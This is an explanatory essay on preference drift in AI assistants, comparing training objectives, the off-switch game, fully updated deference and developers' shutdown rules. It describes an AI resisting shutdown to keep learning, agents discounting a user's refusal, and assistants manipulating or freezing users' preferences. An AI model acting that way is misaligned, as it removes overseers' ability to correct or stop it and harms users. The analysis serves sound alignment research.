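Whether a system influences someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, and call the changes that would happen under inaction the natural evolution of the person's rewards. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes the person's rewards evolve differently from this baseline. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, while some earlier researchers counted an incentive only when the system gains from the change itself. A person whose values have shifted may not care whether the shift helped the system.

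One theorem gives a condition under which long planning horizons create an incentive to change the person. It applies when the person has two possible states of mind, outcomes are deterministic and the change is irreversible. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

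Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. The system loses 110 points by converting him instead of doing nothing, and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. If each later step gained only 0.01, the system would need about 11,000 of them. The e-mail assistant handles that many messages in a little over a year. The theorem may not hold if influence wears off, as the shift in value priorities seemed to do in the chatbot experiment, because the system would have to take the initial loss repeatedly.

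A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve or to increase reward. But it can also hide the damage that influence does later. A news feed optimized only for the next click will show clickbait, because users click on it while they still trust the feed. Users then become disillusioned, and later rewards fall. A system that plans at least two steps ahead avoids this. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons against clickbait, but they add that longer planning might also let a recommender learn to addict its users.

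The best horizon is hard to guess in advance. In another constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing if the horizon is six to 15 steps, but less if it is shorter or longer.

A system that appears to have a short horizon may in effect plan further ahead. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session, and its developers regularly retrain the predictions on the results. It appears to make one choice at a time, but the predictions depend on what it will recommend later, and each retraining reflects its latest behaviour. If the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle of choosing and retraining converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

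### Eight objectives compared

Since adjusting the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Appeal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The person living through a moment judges it | Favours states of mind that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so persuasion has no limit |
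| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changing the person seems to gain nothing | Freezes first preferences or sacrifices the later person to them |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Can't improve on that growth and may still disrupt it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided they change just as they would without the system | Excludes influence altogether | Excludes helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
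| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | The system ignores the future, so it can't plan to shape it | Allows influence that pays immediately and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind | Right if one judgement really is correct | Someone has to identify that judgement |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every state of mind the person could reach | Nobody the person could become is worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

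The next table shows what the AI system should do under each objective in three of the examples. In the news example, ordinary news counts as inaction, a choice Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his original state | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | News until the last step, then clickbait |
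| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Motivate him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Do nothing | Motivate him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Motivate him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Motivate him | Clickbait while users trust the feed |
| Privileged, using the original state | Do nothing | Motivate him | Clickbait |
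| Unambiguously desirable | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

The final reward objective is the most dangerous of these for Bob. Converting him is the best policy even with a horizon of one step, because only the converted Bob scores it. The natural shifts objective fails on the news feed. Users who see ordinary news keep trusting the feed, so the objective scores every piece of clickbait as a trusting user would, even after the real users have lost patience.

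Only constrained real-time reward and the unambiguously desirable objective avoid bad influence in all three columns, and they do it by choosing inaction every time. This is weak evidence that either would be useful in a real assistant. The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues built them to show that failures are possible, not to measure how common they are.

Current training methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommenders that plan for long-term engagement roughly maximise real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on ratings people give after reading its answers, so it resembles final reward and can encourage the model to flatter people or hide information. If one step means a whole turn of conversation, it looks more like myopic reward. *Reinforcement Learning from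 Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, acknowledges that people's preferences "constantly drift", but the standard training procedure fits a single reward function.

The unambiguously desirable objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π qualifies if

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ in Θ.

The system picks a qualifying policy that it can't make better for any state of mind without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

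Such agreement will be rare. The rule forbids an action if the person would object to it in any state of mind that the system could bring about, including states it would never choose to bring about. For example, if a news assistant could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it may not show him even the weather forecast if he would object to that as a conspiracy theorist. A more persuasive system can bring about more states of mind, so there are more possible objections to its actions. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar criticism, that the objective would often lead to inaction in real situations.

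### A fixed ideal behind changing opinions

The privileged objective matters most to whether value learning can finish. Its defenders can argue that what is really good for Bob stays the same even when his opinions change. In ideal observer theory, which the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1952, the standard is how a fully informed and impartial person would evaluate things. In coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, the standard is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. On either view, preference drift changes the evidence about the target but not the target itself, so a learner could in principle finish, and old evidence would stay useful.

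The strongest guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for fixed rewards requires the person's own estimates to converge on those rewards. Nothing ensures that Bob's opinions will converge on those of an ideal Bob, especially if an AI system is influencing Bob's opinions.

The ideal is also very hard to observe, because nobody is fully informed and free of bias. A learner would have to infer it from real behaviour, which requires knowing which mistakes people make. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player or may be trying to lose. The moves alone fit both explanations, and Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that this problem has no general solution. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, so learning can be impossible to finish even when the target is fixed.

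Choosing the ideal is a moral decision. When Diana is tired, she may have a good reason to rest, even if she seems a better judge of whether to exercise when she is energised. Carroll and colleagues doubt that every person has a single true reward function. Even if people do have one, it might recommend different things as their lives change. An ideal adviser could tell Derek to write poetry at 20 and to stop at 40, so an assistant would have to keep learning about his circumstances even after it had learned the ideal.

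### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers first encountered these puzzles in the choices people make for themselves. Parfit argued that nobody can evaluate their life from outside time, because every evaluation takes place at some moment. He discussed a theory that people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues see the initial-reward objective as a rough equivalent of this theory for an AI system.

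*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes several people whose present aims seem an inadequate guide to their decisions. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would regret the novel because it fell short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not having written a book that met them. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he would prefer to leave the money to his children. Alice's request to her assistant has the same structure as Fernando's choice.

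Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, and to choose by a weighted average of their values. Applied to Bob, it gives a definite answer. If original Bob's scores have weight w and converted Bob's have weight 1 − w, doing nothing is better when

10w − 100(1 − w) > −100w + 100(1 − w),

which means that w must exceed about 0.65. With equal weights, the system should convert him.

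The answer depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose, and on the scale of the scores. If converted Bob's scores are all ten times as large just because he is more emphatic, original Bob needs a weight of about 0.95. Carroll and colleagues also note that an agent that reconsiders the weights at every step may make plans and then abandon them. They add that original Bob's scores may already include his view of how much a converted Bob should count, in which case weighting the scores counts that view twice.

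The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that a decision like this can have a rational basis. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* concerns experiences that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. She reviewed Pettigrew's book and, according to Carroll and colleagues, did not find its solution convincing. If Paul is right, Derek has no correct choice, so an assistant can't find one by learning more about him.

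A related debate about outside influence concerns nudges, which present options in a way that makes one choice more likely without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards when fully informed and unbiased. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein in which a government nudges someone to adopt a child, though they would rather remain child-free. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed the parent's values. *Nudging for Changing Selves*, a blog post on the same argument, points out that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass the test.

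The test has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after, but Pettigrew argues that this is not enough on its own. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own condition also requires approval at both times, but from an overall judgement that gives some weight to the person's values at other times. The person's starting point also matters. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he would approve of more conspiracy theories both before and after seeing them. The unambiguously desirable objective would still block them, because he could become the original Bob again.

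### Limits instead of a perfect objective

Recent work mostly tries to limit influence without settling which self is right. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) leaves open whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate change, and asks what would make a change legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and proposes that a system should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy several constraints. The constraints treat preferences as layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and keep beliefs separate from every layer.

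One constraint, inner coherence, concerns conflict between the layers. Let D_t be the disagreement at step t between, for example, what a person wants now and what they value in the long run. The system may use only policies for which

D_0 + γD_1 + γ²D_2 + … + γ^T · D_T ≤ ε,

where γ reduces the weight of later conflict and ε is the most conflict allowed. A system that earned more money for someone by taking up the evenings they wanted for their family could break this limit. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person would object to the whole course of events from the standpoint of their final preferences.

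This is more flexible than requiring inaction, but converted Bob would endorse his own conversion, and his urges and values might agree perfectly. The framework therefore depends on its other constraints, which limit manipulation and require preferences to rest on sound beliefs. Someone also has to set each limit and find a way to measure it, choices that the framework makes explicit but does not settle.

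People may also want their preferences to change, so a ban on influence is too crude. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but would like to value it a little more. He could do this by spending time with a more playful friend. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can express one only indirectly, by giving high scores to actions that would bring about the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) treats such preferences as central to the problem. An assistant that knew Giang's meta-preference could suggest comedies without overriding him. It would have to keep checking that he still held it, because meta-preferences can change too.

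### Why a learner gains from predictable people

An assistant can make its user easier to satisfy. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a person enjoys some tasks more than others and comes to like whatever they do often. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys only handling onions gets three points of enjoyment per dish, while one who enjoys only handling plates gets one. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until the player turned to onions and learned to like them.

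An assistant can also benefit by making its user easier to predict. Stuart Russell pointed this out in *Human Compatible* (2019), and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems* applies the point to systems that predict what users will click. Any learner has the same incentive when changes in preferences are hard to track.

The weekly news summary shows how large it can be, if each question again costs as much as 1.5 successful summaries.

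| Probability of a flip each week | Best interval between questions | Average successes a week, minus the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 weeks | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | about 20 weeks | 0.84 |
| 0 | Ask once | nearly 1 |

If the assistant could slow the user's changes to the second rate, it would gain the equivalent of about nine successful summaries a year. Stopping the changes altogether would gain about 17. In either case, the assistant would ask fewer questions and record a higher success rate without learning anything more about the user. The bandit bounds imply the same incentive. The worst-case loss per round grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so slowing drift to an eighth would halve that loss. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies a bandit recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed while its recommendations are changing them.

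In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers deliberately made participants' preferences easier to learn by training them to compare short sequences of behaviour the way a learning algorithm assumed people would. This can be harmless, because people may learn to express a goal more clearly without changing it. But an assistant that rewards itself for clear and consistent answers can earn that reward either by helping people express their goals or by changing those goals.

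*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) ties flourishing to commitments that people endorse on reflection and can still revise. By this standard, a user whose preferences have stopped changing may be content without flourishing. The paper warns that an AI delegate could pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to change it.

Developers can look for influence on people's preferences before and after release. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes training a model on past user behaviour, using it to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe. One way to define that range is by the changes that would occur without the recommender. The method worked in simulations, but it relies on past data to predict influence that may not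 appear in that data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines Amazon's book recommendations with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences.

A single survey can miss the problem. Suppose half of users prefer brief summaries and half prefer detailed ones, with or without the assistant. The assistant could still have cut the flip probability from 0.05 to 0.01, because the split stays even as long as equal numbers switch in each direction. To detect this, developers would have to follow the same people over time. If they asked 100 users and 100 people in a randomly chosen comparison group every week for ten weeks, they should see about 10 changes among the users and 50 in the comparison group.

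The natural-shifts objective would not detect this either, since it depends only on how likely each state of mind is at each date. The constrained objective would rule the policy out because it compares whole sequences of states. A workable limit could also compare sequences without banning all influence. For example, it could allow changes that users had asked for and forbid the assistant from reducing how often other changes occur. The user's preferences would then keep flipping at their natural rate, and the assistant would have to keep asking every ten weeks.

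## The off-switch game and why deference can fade

Limits on influence work only if people can stop an assistant that breaks them. A capable agent may have a reason to prevent that, since it can't pursue any goal once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which leaving the off switch alone would serve the agent's goal. They found that the agent should be uncertain about what the person wants and treat the person's decision about whether to switch it off as evidence of that.

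### Acting, stopping or asking

The game has a robot and a human, and the robot's only goal is to benefit the human. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can

- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

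A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The value of deferring is the expected gain over the best the robot could do alone:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could fall on either side of zero.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing. If the assistant defers by asking first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring therefore yields 0.6 × 30 = 18, 8 more than booking without asking.

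Waiting for her answer helps only because the answer is linked to the booking's value. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time instead, waiting would yield only 5, because the lightning would stop good bookings as often as bad ones.

The assistant should ask even if it is fairly confident. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

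### How learning reduces the value of deferring

The decline is much steeper if the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The value of deferring is then

Δ = s · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s).

Here φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The probability that the person would overrule the agent's best guess is therefore Φ(−|m|/s). The table shows what happens when the hotel booking has an expected value of 10 and the assistant becomes more certain of that value.

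| Standard deviation s | Chance that the user refuses | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 7.6 |
| 20 | 31% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.0003 |

Halving s from 10 to 5 cuts the value of deferring to about a twentieth, because the user would refuse bookings less often and the refused bookings would be less bad on average.

Ordinary learning is enough to produce this. Suppose the assistant starts with a standard deviation, s, of 30, and after each trip it observes how much the user valued the hotel, with a typical error of 30. After n trips, s is 30/√(n + 1), which is 10 after eight trips, 5 after 35 and 3 after 99. If the assistant's estimate stays near 10, asking remains worthwhile in theory, because the last column never reaches zero. But if each interruption makes the user worse off by the equivalent of 0.5, asking is worthwhile only while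 s is above about 8.5, so the assistant should stop asking after 12 trips.

A designer could try to keep the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this and found that it strengthens the reason to defer but makes the agent less useful, because the agent ignores much of what it has learned. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

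### The problem of fully updated deference

If the assistant has correctly learned what its user likes, it can stop asking about hotels with little harm. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, argues that the same logic would lead a powerful AI to resist being switched off.

In its example, an AI considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one, and no outcome is good for all three. When it begins to pursue the first goal, its programmers move towards the off switch. The AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are now equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 45 points whichever is right, and people, who know the right goal but are less capable than the AI, would score 60. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even though the AI could score 100 if it knew the goal.

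Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the AI will cooperate here, because it could instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve nearly 100. If it can foresee that it will learn the goal later, it has a reason to resist even before it has learned anything.

Designers can't preserve the AI's deference by making the goal impossible to learn. The AI has a reason to let people decide only if it believes their behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If no evidence could resolve its uncertainty, the AI would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as though it had a single fixed goal. It would also have a reason to stop people from editing the rules by which it learns, since new rules might lead it to a different goal.

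*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the argument. Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action. If observing might do harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI should announce its plan and let people decide. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. Russell added that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the right goal zero probability at the start.

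Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, even if it is still uncertain. He worries that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would leave the AI, at that point, with an estimate far from what people value.

Defenders of uncertainty can also question whether the AI in the example is wrong to refuse. If one of its three goals is right and it reasons well, people would get nearly 100 from letting it continue and only 60 from stopping it. Refusal is a disaster only if the AI is mistaken, and the fault then lies in its initial assumptions or reasoning rather than in its updating.

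That correctly identifies the fault, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the learning procedure is wrong. An AI with a flawed procedure would become more confident in the wrong answer and defer less as it gathered evidence. If designers had a procedure they trusted to find the right answer, they could run it and inspect the result before giving the AI any power. The AI's uncertainty can protect people while learning is incomplete, but they still need a correct learning procedure.

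Arbital suggests that an AI would defer only if it expected its own conclusions about the goal to be wrong, however much evidence it considered, and expected people to do better. Nobody has shown how to build such an AI, because an ordinary reasoner that expected to be wrong in a particular way would correct for it.

### What drift changes

If preferences keep drifting, the agent never has all the evidence. Suppose the hotel's value to the user moves by about 5 points between trips, and each trip gives the assistant an estimate of that value with the same typical error of 30. The standard deviation of the assistant's uncertainty before each booking then settles at about 12.8. Whenever it estimates the value at 10, asking is worth about 1.6 points, and this is as true on the thousandth trip as on the hundredth.

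Slow drift may not be enough to justify asking. If the value moves by about 1 point between trips, the standard deviation settles at about 5.5 and asking is worth only 0.08. If each interruption subtracts 0.5, the value must move by more than about 2.3 points between trips for asking to remain worthwhile at that estimate.

Fast drift has no such effect if the agent can predict it. If a user reliably comes to value comfort by 2 points more each year, the assistant can add the 2 points without asking. The assistant can also observe drift as it happens. Suppose it reads the user's messages just before every booking and infers the current value with a typical error of 3 instead of 30. Her preference still moves by 5 points between trips, but the assistant's standard deviation is now about 2.7, and asking is worth about 0.00005.

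Drift also gives an AI more reason to keep learning than to let people turn it off. If people's preferences keep changing, the AI always has a reason to study them, but it can do so while refusing to be turned off. In the three-goal example, drift would change the AI's best plan from studying people once to studying them indefinitely, but the AI would still expect to do better by staying on.

An agent that expects a user's preferences to change could even discount her refusal. If it expected her to be glad of the hotel next year, it might treat her objection now as temporary. Whether that is right depends on whose judgement the agent should serve, and uncertainty about her preferences does not settle that question.

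### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to cases where neither side has all the relevant information. It proves that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. An AI can therefore always defer to a rational person who has all its relevant information, but it never needs to defer if it has all of the person's.

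Changing preferences therefore give an AI a reason to defer only while people know something about their current wishes that the AI can't find out for itself. An assistant with access to someone's messages, purchases and calendar may have little left to learn by asking.

If an AI and a person both have private information, it can be worse for the AI to always defer than to sometimes act alone, even if the person is perfectly rational. In one example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has written code that works on one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

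| Operating system | Running code written for 1.0 | Running code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it yields +2. The overall average is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type. The user then knows that any code the AI asks about is for version 2.0, so she can refuse it on version 1.0 and avoid the crash. The average is higher even though the older code now sometimes fails on version 2.0.

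If the AI can tell the user which code it wrote, she can approve only the two good combinations. The average is then 2, and the AI can always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that this works in general if the AI can communicate everything it observed.

Partly improving the user's information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example, there are three possible operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time, which yields 1 on average. When she sees the full version number, the best plan yields 1.33, but the AI runs one type of code without asking. Her extra information allows a new division of labour that requires the AI to act alone more often. Limited communication can also reduce deference in this way.

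In these examples, the AI skips the question only because doing so gives the user a better result on average. The danger is that the payoffs designers write down may omit some of what people want, and may also become outdated if preferences drift.

### When the answer may be wrong

The case for deferring weakens if people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse adults who make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that such a person allows an action worth U is

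1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means less reliable decisions. With a β of 5, the user would wrongly refuse a booking worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time. An assistant that was certain of the booking's value would lose about 1.2 on average by asking.

Neth shows that a few mistakes by the user can remove the assistant's reason to defer. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, and the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because she misspoke or is deceiving herself about what she wants. Asking yields 40.5 − 41ε on average and booking at once yields 40, so asking is better only if ε is below about 1.2 per cent. If the range is instead −40 to 60, asking yields 18 − 26ε and booking yields 10, so asking is better until ε reaches about 31 per cent. The more confident the assistant is that the hotel is worth booking, the fewer mistakes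 it takes to remove its reason to defer.

In the kidney-allocation study, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of those choices were close and a mistake would have mattered little, but 1.2 per cent still seems a demanding standard.

An agent may also want to hear the answer without being willing to obey it. If ε is 2 per cent, deferring yields about 39.7, which is worse than booking at once. If the assistant could instead ask and then make its own decision, it would book the hotel even after a refusal. It would still put the expected value of the booking at about 2.8, because she might have answered wrongly and the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

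One could object that an assistant is sensible to ignore an instruction that is probably a mistake. Neth agrees, provided the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. However, the game was attractive because designers could leave the assistant uncertain instead of having to specify people's preferences correctly. If its obedience depends on its initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. They also may not get a second chance, as in an example Neth borrows from Russell, where an AI is confident in its plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, and a side effect permanently turns the sky orange.

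Some agents might not want the answer. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information before a decision never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers may prefer agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that don't assign exact probabilities when evidence is thin. Both kinds can have reason to avoid information, the first because evidence might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real agent has to allow for errors in its own updating. Any doubt about whether it will update correctly, however small, makes refusing free information the better choice in some situations.

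These results show that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, but not how often deference would fail. Neth acknowledges that nothing in today's AI systems obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the theory. People already give misleading answers, so those are a more immediate concern than agents that avoid information.

### Deference as a standing rule

Developers can instead require deference whether or not the model is uncertain. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says a new section requires models to support oversight, correction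 and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with people's decisions.

The revised Spec also covers predicted preferences, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry e-mail, but it must not act on its forecast of her later choice as though she had already made it. An assistant that followed this rule would still need permission even after it had learned to predict perfectly how its user's preferences would change, whereas in the off-switch game it would then have no reason to ask.

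Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to preserve meaningful human control and to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must abandon a task they can't finish within the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

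Anthropic also has a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. A developer can combine the two approaches by training a model to have good values and still requiring it to accept correction in case the training failed.

The best argument for a rule requiring deference is that designers have doubts about the AI that it may not share. Suppose an AI is nearly certain that an action is worth 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2. By its own estimate, asking first gains about one ten-millionth of a point, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption loses 0.5 points. Its designers think there is a 1 per cent chance that its learning procedure has gone wrong and that the action would really do 1,000 points of damage. If people would recognise the damage and refuse,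 asking saves 10 points on average, far more than the 0.5 lost. Further learning by the AI would not remove the designers' reason for the rule, because their doubt is about how the AI learns. A rule can work in this case because the AI doesn't have to weigh the benefit of deferring.

The rule leads to a worse outcome if the AI is right and the person is wrong. In the file-deletion example, always asking yielded 1 when 1.75 was possible. A rule also has to specify who may give orders, or the self-driving car would have to obey the toddler. OpenAI's Spec has a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, but conflicts between one person's instructions at different times are harder to resolve. A rule that the latest instruction always prevails would settle Alice's conflicting requests about fast food, but she could then never use the assistant to hold herself to an earlier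 decision.

These objections are much stronger for ordinary tasks than for shutdown. Wrongly cancelling a hotel booking causes a little inconvenience, and someone can usually switch a system back on after stopping it by mistake. Harm from a powerful system that refuses to stop may be permanent. This favours a strict rule about accepting shutdown and correction, with more room for judgement about when to ask permission. The division doesn't work everywhere, since switching off a car on a motorway can be dangerous.

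Making a model follow the rule is much harder than writing it down. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. There is also no reliable mathematical method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work that tried to add acceptance of shutdown to an agent's existing goal. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, which left it no reason to protect the switch from accidents.

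An obedient AI can still influence what people want. An assistant could accept every refusal and still gradually change its user's preferences until she refused less often. Neth notes that an AI would still have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy even if it always let them switch it off.

When preferences drift, a rule that only requires the assistant to accept correction leaves the user to notice that something needs correcting. If the e-mail assistant keeps writing brief drafts that its user finds tolerable, she may never object, even though she would now prefer detailed ones. The assistant would then be obeying her perfectly while following an outdated preference, so it also needs a reason to ask her when she has said nothing.

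## How often an assistant should check a preference that drifts

Because preferences drift, an assistant has reason to check with a user even when she hasn't objected. The longer it has been since she last answered, the more the assistant gains by letting her decide. It should ask once that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting her.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Once a period, an assistant can carry out a routine action, such as reordering the same coffee. It estimates that the order is worth m to the user, while doing nothing is worth 0. When the assistant asks, the user decides about that order herself, and her answer leaves the assistant's estimate with a variance of 0.0625, or a typical error of 0.25. Drift adds 0.01 to the variance in every period, so n periods later it is

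0.0625 + 0.01n.

Each question subtracts 0.01 from the payoff. The assistant uses the formula from the off-switch game to calculate the value of deferring on the next order, and it asks as soon as that value exceeds 0.01.

If m is 1, asking again straight after an answer would gain only about 0.000002, because the user would almost certainly approve. After 28 periods, the typical error has grown to 0.59, the chance that she would refuse is about 4 per cent, and the gain from asking just exceeds 0.01. If m is 3, a refusal is much less likely and the assistant can wait 203 periods. It keeps asking at these intervals forever, because each answer reduces the variance to 0.0625 and drift then increases it again. Without drift, the variance would stay at 0.0625 and the assistant would never ask again.

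The interval is inversely proportional to the speed of drift. When m is 1, drift of 0.001 a period lengthens the interval to 274 periods, and drift of 0.1 shortens it to three. These intervals are calculated as if the estimate stays at m, but an answer usually moves it. If the estimate fell to 0, the assistant would have no idea whether the user wanted the coffee, and it should ask every time.

An assistant that follows this rule asks too rarely, because the rule includes only the benefit to the next order. An answer also improves later orders, until it goes out of date. The assistant can account for this by choosing the interval between questions that minimizes the average loss from mistaken orders and from asking.

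| Estimated value m | Interval if only the next order counts | Interval if later orders count too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every period | Every period |
| 1 | 28 periods | about 12 periods |
| 3 | 203 periods | about 80 periods |

For m = 1, the shorter interval reduces the average loss from about 0.0034 to 0.0012 per period. If there is no drift, counting later orders may justify asking some extra questions early on, but not indefinitely. Even an answer that removed all the remaining uncertainty would take about 5,600 orders to make up for the burden of asking.

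In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the narrower rule into language-model agents. The agent estimates how likely the user is to want each of several things, then simulates her possible answers to each question it could ask. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the burden of asking. They tested the agent on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the agent reached a set level of confidence.

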